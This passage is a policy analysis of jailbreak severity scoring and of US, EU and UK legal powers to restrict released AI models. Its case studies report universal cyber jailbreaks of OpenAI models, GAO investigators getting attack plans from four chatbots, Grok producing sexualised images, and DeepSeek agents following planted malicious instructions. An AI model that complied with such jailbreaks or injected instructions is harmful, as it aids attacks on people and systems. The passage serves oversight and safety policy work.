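Anthropic cites CVSS as the kind of shared standard that jailbreaks lack. Nearly two decades of CVSS use have also shown what can go wrong with such a standard.

CVSS users often disagree about scores. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 users and found that they rated some parts of the score inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. Most users knew about the problems and still found the system useful.

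Graders will probably agree less on a jailbreak scale than on CVSS at first. A CVSS grader asks fairly concrete questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, while a CJS grader has to decide what "significantly accelerates domain experts", which depends on the expert, the task and the tools available that month. The obvious check would be to have several graders score the same ten reports independently and to publish how far apart their scores are on each axis.

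The other problem was that people used CVSS for decisions it could not support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CVSS base scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, yet the US government used them for years to set repair deadlines. CISA has now replaced those deadlines with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which the user answers a series of questions to decide what to do.

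Security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that this system can give the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build at present because it would need records of real attacks, most of which are in developers' private logs.

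The severity of a jailbreak also depends on context. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft would similarly judge severity by consequences such as unauthorised access, not by the technique alone. Neither CJS nor the CNAS proposal has an axis for what the jailbroken model is connected to. This omission matters less to a government considering a model's general release than to a company deciding whether to switch off its own agent.

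### Developers who grade their own flaws

Under most current arrangements, the company whose safeguard failed decides how serious the failure was, even though it has a reputation to protect. Anthropic evaluates submissions to its bounty programme by its "sole criteria and discretion" and pays according to an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such rubrics differ so much that one developer's top-severity finding might barely interest another.

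CJS is an improvement because it is public, so an outsider with the evidence can grade the same finding and compare. The rule against lowering the initial level also removes one opportunity for a company to argue for a lower grade. But the rule on zeros creates another, because a developer that can show that there was no capability gain doesn't have to argue about anything else, and it usually runs the comparison itself. After Amazon's report, Anthropic chose the baseline models, ran them and announced the result without giving the number of tries. The result may well be correct, but the process would have looked the same if a company had wanted a CJS-0.

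It still makes sense to involve the developer, which has the logs, the unguarded model and the staff to produce a first grade within hours. Anthropic is also drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, competitors that might object if it understated the severity of its own failures. But all four companies have an interest in a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but still describes Anthropic as bidding to write the industry's rulebook.

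Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want it extended to other catastrophic risks. They would keep self-grading for now, but with a public rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to apply and an independent appeal for disputed grades. Resilient Cyber would move the scale to a body that doesn't sell models, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias.

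*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and publish them within six months. The levels would grade models and the safeguards they need but not particular jailbreaks, so officials would still need a way to grade those.

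Government graders have their own biases. The NSA, for example, reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon's finding. The simplest safeguard may be to have the developer and a government tester score each serious finding separately, then compare their scores on each axis. In June, the developer would have scored capability gain at 0 and the government tester perhaps at 4, and both sides would have known from that disagreement which experiment to run.

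### From a grade to a response

Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A rule that any jailbreak justifies a restriction would therefore take every model off the market, so a government has to decide how severe a jailbreak it will tolerate and how to respond at each level above that.

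CNAS proposes a range of measures, from mild to drastic:

1. Patch the particular jailbreak.
2. Correct the safeguards more generally.
3. Limit access to people whose identity the developer has verified.
4. Cut off public access.

Officials can also help likely targets strengthen their defences, whatever happens to the model. CNAS wants stronger and faster measures for higher risks and doesn't specify which scores call for which measures, but its axes suggest some answers. A patch should be enough for a narrow jailbreak, even one with a real capability gain. A universal jailbreak probably needs a wider correction, because attackers can look for variants of whatever the developer has patched. Verified access makes sense when the safeguards are in doubt but defenders need the model. The case for cutting off public access is strongest when the gain is large, the technique is spreading and no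 fix is close.

In June the government used roughly the reverse order. The export order led to a complete shutdown. Lutnick then let approved organisations back onto Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Starting with the most drastic measure is defensible when nobody yet knows the capability gain and the worst case is a successful attack on a bank. It is much easier to defend if officials set a date for grading the finding and agree to ease the restrictions if the grade is low. Neither CNAS nor Anthropic includes such a time limit.

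Anthropic proposes to use its scale to decide how quickly to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. This is only an example, but a government would want the developer to act well before such an attack was under way.

A fixed threshold, such as no restriction below CJS-3, would let developers know which findings could lead to a restriction. It would also encourage disputes over findings near the boundary between two levels, and CISA's experience with CVSS deadlines suggests that a score alone shouldn't determine the response. A threshold could instead require officials to check the finding within days and give reasons for the measure they choose.

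### What had become of the draft by late 2026

No revised version of CJS seems to have appeared, but by 9 November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had released something close to a successor, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

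The Forum uses nearly the same four axes, also for cyber jailbreaks only, and scores each from 0 to 3. It combines capability gain and scope into a rating for severity, and ease of deployment and discovery into one for likelihood. Some of its changes address weaknesses in CJS:

- Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score, so a trivial gain can't become a serious rating just because the technique is easy and public.
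- The top score for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs much like one without safeguards. For Fable 5 the natural comparison would be Mythos 5, which is what the Firefox test would have shown.
- Ease of discovery depends on what it costs to find the technique, in computing, special access or equipment. A prompt as plain as "fix this code" would presumably score high even while its finder kept it secret.

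The Forum also stresses that a score of zero means ordinary policies and security practices should deal with the jailbreak, which may still be harmful. It is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. According to Kumari, the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks.

No government appears to have tied either scale to a threshold for action. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell whether it contained a severity threshold. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation,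 which include notifying the government. The practices cover AI agents that get around their operators' controls without instruction (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*), which is a different problem from a person jailbreaking a model.

In the autumn, the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary commitment that requires internal controls and outside auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes it but argues that companies still don't know when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

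## What the law lets a government do to a released model

In 2026 no American law gave officials a general power to take an unsafe AI model off the market. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive American goods and know-how from foreign rivals. The European Union has a law written for AI models, and since August 2026 its regulator has been able to seek a model's recall. Britain has only narrower laws written for other purposes.

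### How the June order worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. "Technology" here means information, such as a blueprint, that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

Commerce also treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports, because information can reach a foreigner without crossing a border. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled blueprint to a Brazilian colleague in her office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, and she needs a licence as she would to send it there. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply if the colleague is an American citizen or permanent resident.

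Commerce usually controls exports through published rules that apply to everyone. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered every foreign person.

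He cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for using the second power, but it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

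### Why a jailbreak led to a rule about nationality

Amazon's technique would have worked just as well for an American as for a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by citizenship, the order would have barred a Portuguese nurse who used Fable 5 to plan her shifts, but left the model, with its flaw, available to any criminal with American citizenship. This mismatch arose because officials used export law, which covers what foreigners receive and gave Lutnick no direct power to make Anthropic repair a safeguard or withdraw a product from Americans.

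Americans lost access anyway, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Steptoe points out that to keep the models running, the company would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them.

The order therefore stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not comply with it narrowly. A developer that already checked its customers' passports could have complied without fixing the flaw.

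### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". He argues that Lutnick relied on powers that weren't designed for publicly available AI systems, especially when users reach the model only through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Fable 5's users send prompts and receive answers, but the model's weights never leave the servers.

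Commerce's own guidance supports him. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export-control bureau treated remote use of software as outside its controls, provided the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law already covered such access.

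The government could still defend the order in several ways. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal authority for it "plausible" and says the weights fit that authority most clearly, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would affect only the foreign Anthropic staff who handle them, and those staff might include the people best able to fix the problem.

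Commerce could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because they might contain information needed to develop attack software already subject to export controls. This argument would match what officials feared. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

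A third argument concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers let a rival copy the model's abilities, giving it access may amount to handing over some of the technology. The Harvard essay replies that, with ordinary software, a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to the source code, yet Commerce does not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

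The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users. For years, Commerce told companies that remote use was not an export, and it published no explanation for changing its position.

Bullock also objects on free speech grounds. American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, so an order that stops people from using a model might have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts sometimes accept limits on speech for strong security reasons, so some restrictions could still be lawful, but officials would have to give those reasons to a judge.

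Export law also exempts software that is already widely available, and the Harvard essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption. If letting somebody use Fable 5 counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released it to hundreds of millions of people, which looks a lot like publishing it. Commerce could answer that customers may use the model but can't copy it or pass it on.

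### The case for acting first

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives an export lawyer's case for the order. On this reading, officials who think a jailbreak could give foreigners access to cyber capabilities should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. An ordinary rule, with public notice and time for comments, can take months, while a hostile intelligence service could use the technique the same weekend.

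There is also a case for secrecy, since publishing a full account of the officials' reasons might have shown attackers which technique to try on other models. And officials dealing with foreign spies often have to act before they know everything. Some of the administration's opponents shared its concern. Steptoe quotes Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, who called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and said he agreed with the administration.

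Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, accepts that national security requires discretion but objects to "the absence of any meaningful process" (quoted in Gold, *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*). She also thinks an administration that governs this way will bring about the heavy regulation it wants to avoid, because the damage will lead people to demand regulation.

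Loveless and Tillipman disagree less than they seem to. Loveless's argument supports a quick order, but it depends on somebody examining the merits afterwards. Tillipman's complaint is strongest here, because Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and set no date for a review.

### Evidence, hearings and appeals in the United States

"Unacceptable risk" is a low and vague standard. Commerce does not have to reproduce a jailbreak, measure its capability gain or consult an independent expert before it sends a letter. A red-team report can support the decision, but the law doesn't require one or define what a good one contains.

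The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June wanted to know what he had relied on. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for:

- the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind his decision, and who had prepared them;
- the factual basis for thinking that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models;
- when officials first told the developer of their concerns, and whether they asked it to pause or repair the model before they issued the order;
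- who could restore access, and by what criteria.

A developer could reasonably want to know these things too, but Commerce did not have to tell Anthropic most of them before acting. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they say Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Lutnick had cited both the power over emerging technologies and the military-intelligence power. Kessler answered in July that a letter to one company needs no interagency review, an answer that fits the military-intelligence power better.

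A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence. Commerce's rules also let people appeal against many of the export bureau's decisions within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the undersecretary who runs the bureau. In June that was Kessler, who had joined some of the calls with Amodei. The restriction stays in force during an appeal unless he agrees to suspend it.

The grounds for challenging a decision under the 2018 export law in court are limited because Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision. A challenger therefore has to argue mainly that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

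Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the order exceeded the 2018 law. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the suit was filed. A judge would then have had to ask whether there was still anything to decide, so a short restriction can end before any court rules on it.

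In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also gave no protection to customers, who had no say when they lost the model in June.

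Commerce could make the power more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control under a temporary category already in the export rules. Every developer could then see the threshold. This would make it harder to restrict one company for something its competitors also do, though it wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export.

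### The voluntary review and GPT-5.6 Sol

The voluntary review in Trump's executive order of 2 June covers only some new models. Under the text the White House published, the director of the NSA decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials and uses a classified set of tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The release to partners may itself come well before the public release.

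The order includes a disclaimer that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June directive was the compulsory clearance that the order had ruled out. That fairly describes the directive's effect, but Anthropic probably couldn't have used this argument in court. The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Trump left in place the powers that departments already had under other laws, and he wrote that the order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government.

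Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the administration limited access to another developer's model without any publicly known order. On Friday 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, its new model GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that there were about 20 of these customers and that OpenAI did not name them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days before the announcement.

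OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold. It accepted the limit as a temporary step but did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, objected that political appointees were choosing who could use the newest models with no law, process or oversight.

Officials don't need evidence or a legal basis to make a request, and a company that agrees to one has no decision to appeal. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models in a day, and Spencer Fane argues that orders backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. We can therefore infer little from OpenAI's agreement about whether it thought the risk justified the limit.

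### What changed by December 2026

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August. In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation. The accord could produce better evidence about a model's flaws, but it gives officials no new legal power to act on that evidence.

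Commerce has also made a new rule about remote use, but it covers chips rather than models. The interim rule, issued on 16 November, is aimed at Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unlike the letter to Anthropic, such a rule applies to a whole industry.

Members of Congress have proposed several firmer powers. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a draft from Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*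 describes another bill, which would require review before release. Anthropic has privately given Congress its own draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What they would have to find | What they could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
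| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The system has caused certain catastrophic incidents | Shut it down |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules that Commerce writes | Abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Changes that the developer must generally make before release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control | Halt the model's release or use |

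Only some of these powers could have applied to Fable 5 in June. The Kill Switch Act would not have applied because no catastrophe had happened. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review a model before its release or after a substantial change. It would not cover a jailbreak found later in an unchanged product. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead.

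The FRONTIER Act comes closest to granting the power Lutnick wanted. He could have used it to suspend Fable 5 for users of every nationality, but only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. Amazon's report, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, would not have supported that finding. Officials would have needed evidence that the same technique gave access to much more of Mythos 5's abilities.

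Anthropic's draft would put the greatest burden on the government. A judge would see the evidence before the model went offline, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Anthropic benefits from a rule that would have made the June order harder to issue, but its position is at least consistent with an essay Amodei published days before the order, which Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The draft's threshold might still be too high for the government to act on an early warning, because testers who find a universal jailbreak may be unable to estimate how many people it could kill.

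None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January, but Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it.

### The European Union's route to a recall

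The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them when Amazon reported its finding in June. A case would normally develop in stages:

1. Request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its technical documents and anything else it needs to check whether the developer has followed the Act. It must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline.
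2. Evaluation. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if those documents aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the board of member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts, and can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code.
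3. Measures. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for access or measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Anthropic's commitments in June, as the company published them, were looser than such binding commitments.

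The evidence the Commission needs depends on the action it requests. To request measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Amazon's report alone would not meet that test, though it could prompt the AI Office to start an evaluation. Article 93 doesn't repeat those words for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission must still act proportionately under general EU law, so it would have trouble defending a recall if a new classifier would solve the problem.

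The developer has a right to respond under Article 94, which applies the procedural rules of the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In an emergency, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had until late June to answer a notice sent on 12 June, unless the Commission had declared the matter urgent.

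Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request made under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a developer that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information. The Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before it imposes a fine.

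A developer usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and can also ask the court to suspend the decision while the case is pending. If the decision imposes a fine, the court can also change the amount. It is less certain that a developer could challenge an Article 93 request on its own, because the court would first have to agree that the request is legally binding. The threat of a fine suggests that the request is binding.

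As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under these powers. It may have asked for information or begun an evaluation without telling the public, since the Act doesn't require it to announce either.

European regulators have much clearer authority than American ones, and their procedure requires them to consider better questions. But the procedure is untested and probably slow. An official with a credible report of an attack in progress would have to rely on the emergency exception, and nobody yet knows how readily the Commission would use it.

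### What the United Kingdom can do

Britain has no statute that lets a minister order a model off the market because of a jailbreak. UK AISI relies on developers' agreement and can't compel them to give it access or fix their models. Ministers can ask a company to hold a model back, much as the White House asked OpenAI.

British regulators can act when a finding falls within their field. If a jailbreak made a model reveal people's private details, the data-protection regulator could order the company to stop processing that data unlawfully. The regulator must give reasons, and in urgent cases it can demand compliance in as little as 24 hours. The company can appeal to a tribunal. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act and can ask a court to block some services that break it. Parliament wrote that law mainly to deal with illegal content and protect children, so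 it would be a poor fit for a jailbreak that gets a model to find software flaws.

Britain also controls exports of sensitive technology, but those controls would do little about a model that an American company runs on American servers. If Amazon had taken its finding to the British government, officials there would have depended on Anthropic's cooperation or on action by the United States.

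## Which findings led to restrictions and which did not

A government may have power over a released model and never use it. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to an export order about a day after senior officials heard of it. Other testers reported flaws in 2025 and 2026 that look at least as serious, but governments mostly left those models on sale. Officials have also restricted AI products over problems that could be found without a red team.

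### UK AISI's jailbreaks of two OpenAI models

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model used tools to carry out a task.

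The institute also measured how well GPT-5.5 could hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a set of 95 security puzzles at four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos that Anthropic kept from general release, succeeded 68.6% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4% of the time. The testers then tried the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. The network had no defenders, so a real company might be a harder target.

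On these numbers, the GPT-5.5 finding looks worse than Amazon's. UK AISI's jailbreak worked on the whole list of requests, and GPT-5.5 itself was about as good at hacking as the model Anthropic had held back. An American official later defended the Fable 5 order by saying that rival models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official may have meant the newer Mythos 5, but GPT-5.5 had at least reached the bar as it stood in April.

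OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the test. UK AISI wanted to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it, so nobody outside the company had confirmed the fix when the institute published its results. No government appears to have restricted the model or demanded proof that the fix worked.

Much the same happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's own account, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they seemed to reduce the model's skill only slightly. Penligent is a security vendor with a commercial interest in alarming findings, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

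Penligent adds that OpenAI reproduced the attacks UK AISI reported and took measures against them. Those measures offer limited reassurance, because testers who succeed in every round have shown that another attack usually works.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why the company considered a broad launch safe anyway. Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI therefore rated its cyber risk High rather than Critical, the top level. The company says the new safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip.

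OpenAI published this card on 9 July, 13 days after Sol's limited first release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the limited release to the government's request, and there is no sign that UK AISI's jailbreaks prompted it.

### Attack plans from four chatbots

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes covert tests of the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people, and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Using common bypass techniques, they got a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. All four platforms suggested specific targets, and three suggested when to strike. The investigators checked the plans with experts and through research and surveillance of the sites.

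The safeguards worked some of the time. One company told GAO that more than 300 prompts had drawn harmless answers, refusals and redirections towards something safer in roughly equal shares. But Kevin Walsh, one of the report's authors, said the investigators still "got the nefarious information", according to FedScoop. OpenAI conceded that three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies.

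A plan can be usable despite such a small number. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled their plans from many responses and added outside sources and their own experience. Similarly, a customer of the bookseller's chatbot could work out the culprit from 20 answers that never name him, and a developer that counts bad answers one at a time would see very little wrong.

The companies' monitoring did not stop the investigators either. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was for safety or by mistake. SpaceXAI argued that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. A paid account leaves records that police can trace, but it would not have prevented an attack.

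GAO wrote the report for Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. It is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. By then, all four companies said their products had improved. OpenAI had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but GAO did not verify this result. In an October letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic was still asking for enough detail to reproduce the results. The covert method showed what an ordinary customer could get, but it also meant that the people who could fix the flaw waited months for details.

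No restriction had followed by early December, but less than three weeks had passed, so it would be unfair to say that officials ignored the finding. GAO has no power to impose a restriction. It also made no recommendations, because it normally addresses them to government agencies and this review covered private products. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, said one of its first hearings would be about AI. She wants stronger safeguards before release and a duty to report illegal activity to the police.

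The report would also have been an awkward basis for a restriction, because GAO concealed which platform had produced which plan and agreed that its tests could not rank the platforms. An official would have had to restrict all four of the country's most popular chatbots or pick one without evidence that it was the worst.

### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a real woman and ask Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. This required no jailbreak. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the people in them appeared to be children.

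AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

The largest figure came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued. On 22 January it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group had examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images. Its estimate for children therefore rests on about 100 pictures, and chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. Someone also had to judge each person's age by eye. But even a large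 error would leave thousands of such images, and X's users had seen many of them.

The 3 million estimate came too late to explain the first restrictions. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one of xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, on 14 January. Only the European Commission's formal investigation, opened on 26 January, came after it. The earlier counts could have influenced the other decisions, and they gave journalists a sense of scale. But officials could also see the images and hear from the women in them, so they would probably have acted without any count.

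The company's response seems to have mattered more. Malaysia's regulator said it had written to X and xAI before blocking Grok, and that their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers, but this did not end the abuse. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia restored it with conditions on 1 February.

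### DeepSeek's privacy and DeepSeek's safeguards

Governments restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek early in 2025, months before CAISI published its tests of the company's models. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and where it kept the data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea at the privacy regulator's urging, and resumed them in April after changing its privacy terms. Australia and Taiwan barred their officials from using DeepSeek at work, mainly because they feared that government information would leak.

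None of these decisions depended on a jailbreak. The Italian authority needed to know only whether the company could account for people's data, not whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

CAISI's evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, had an interest in American models looking better, but a little bias in the scoring could not explain a gap this wide.

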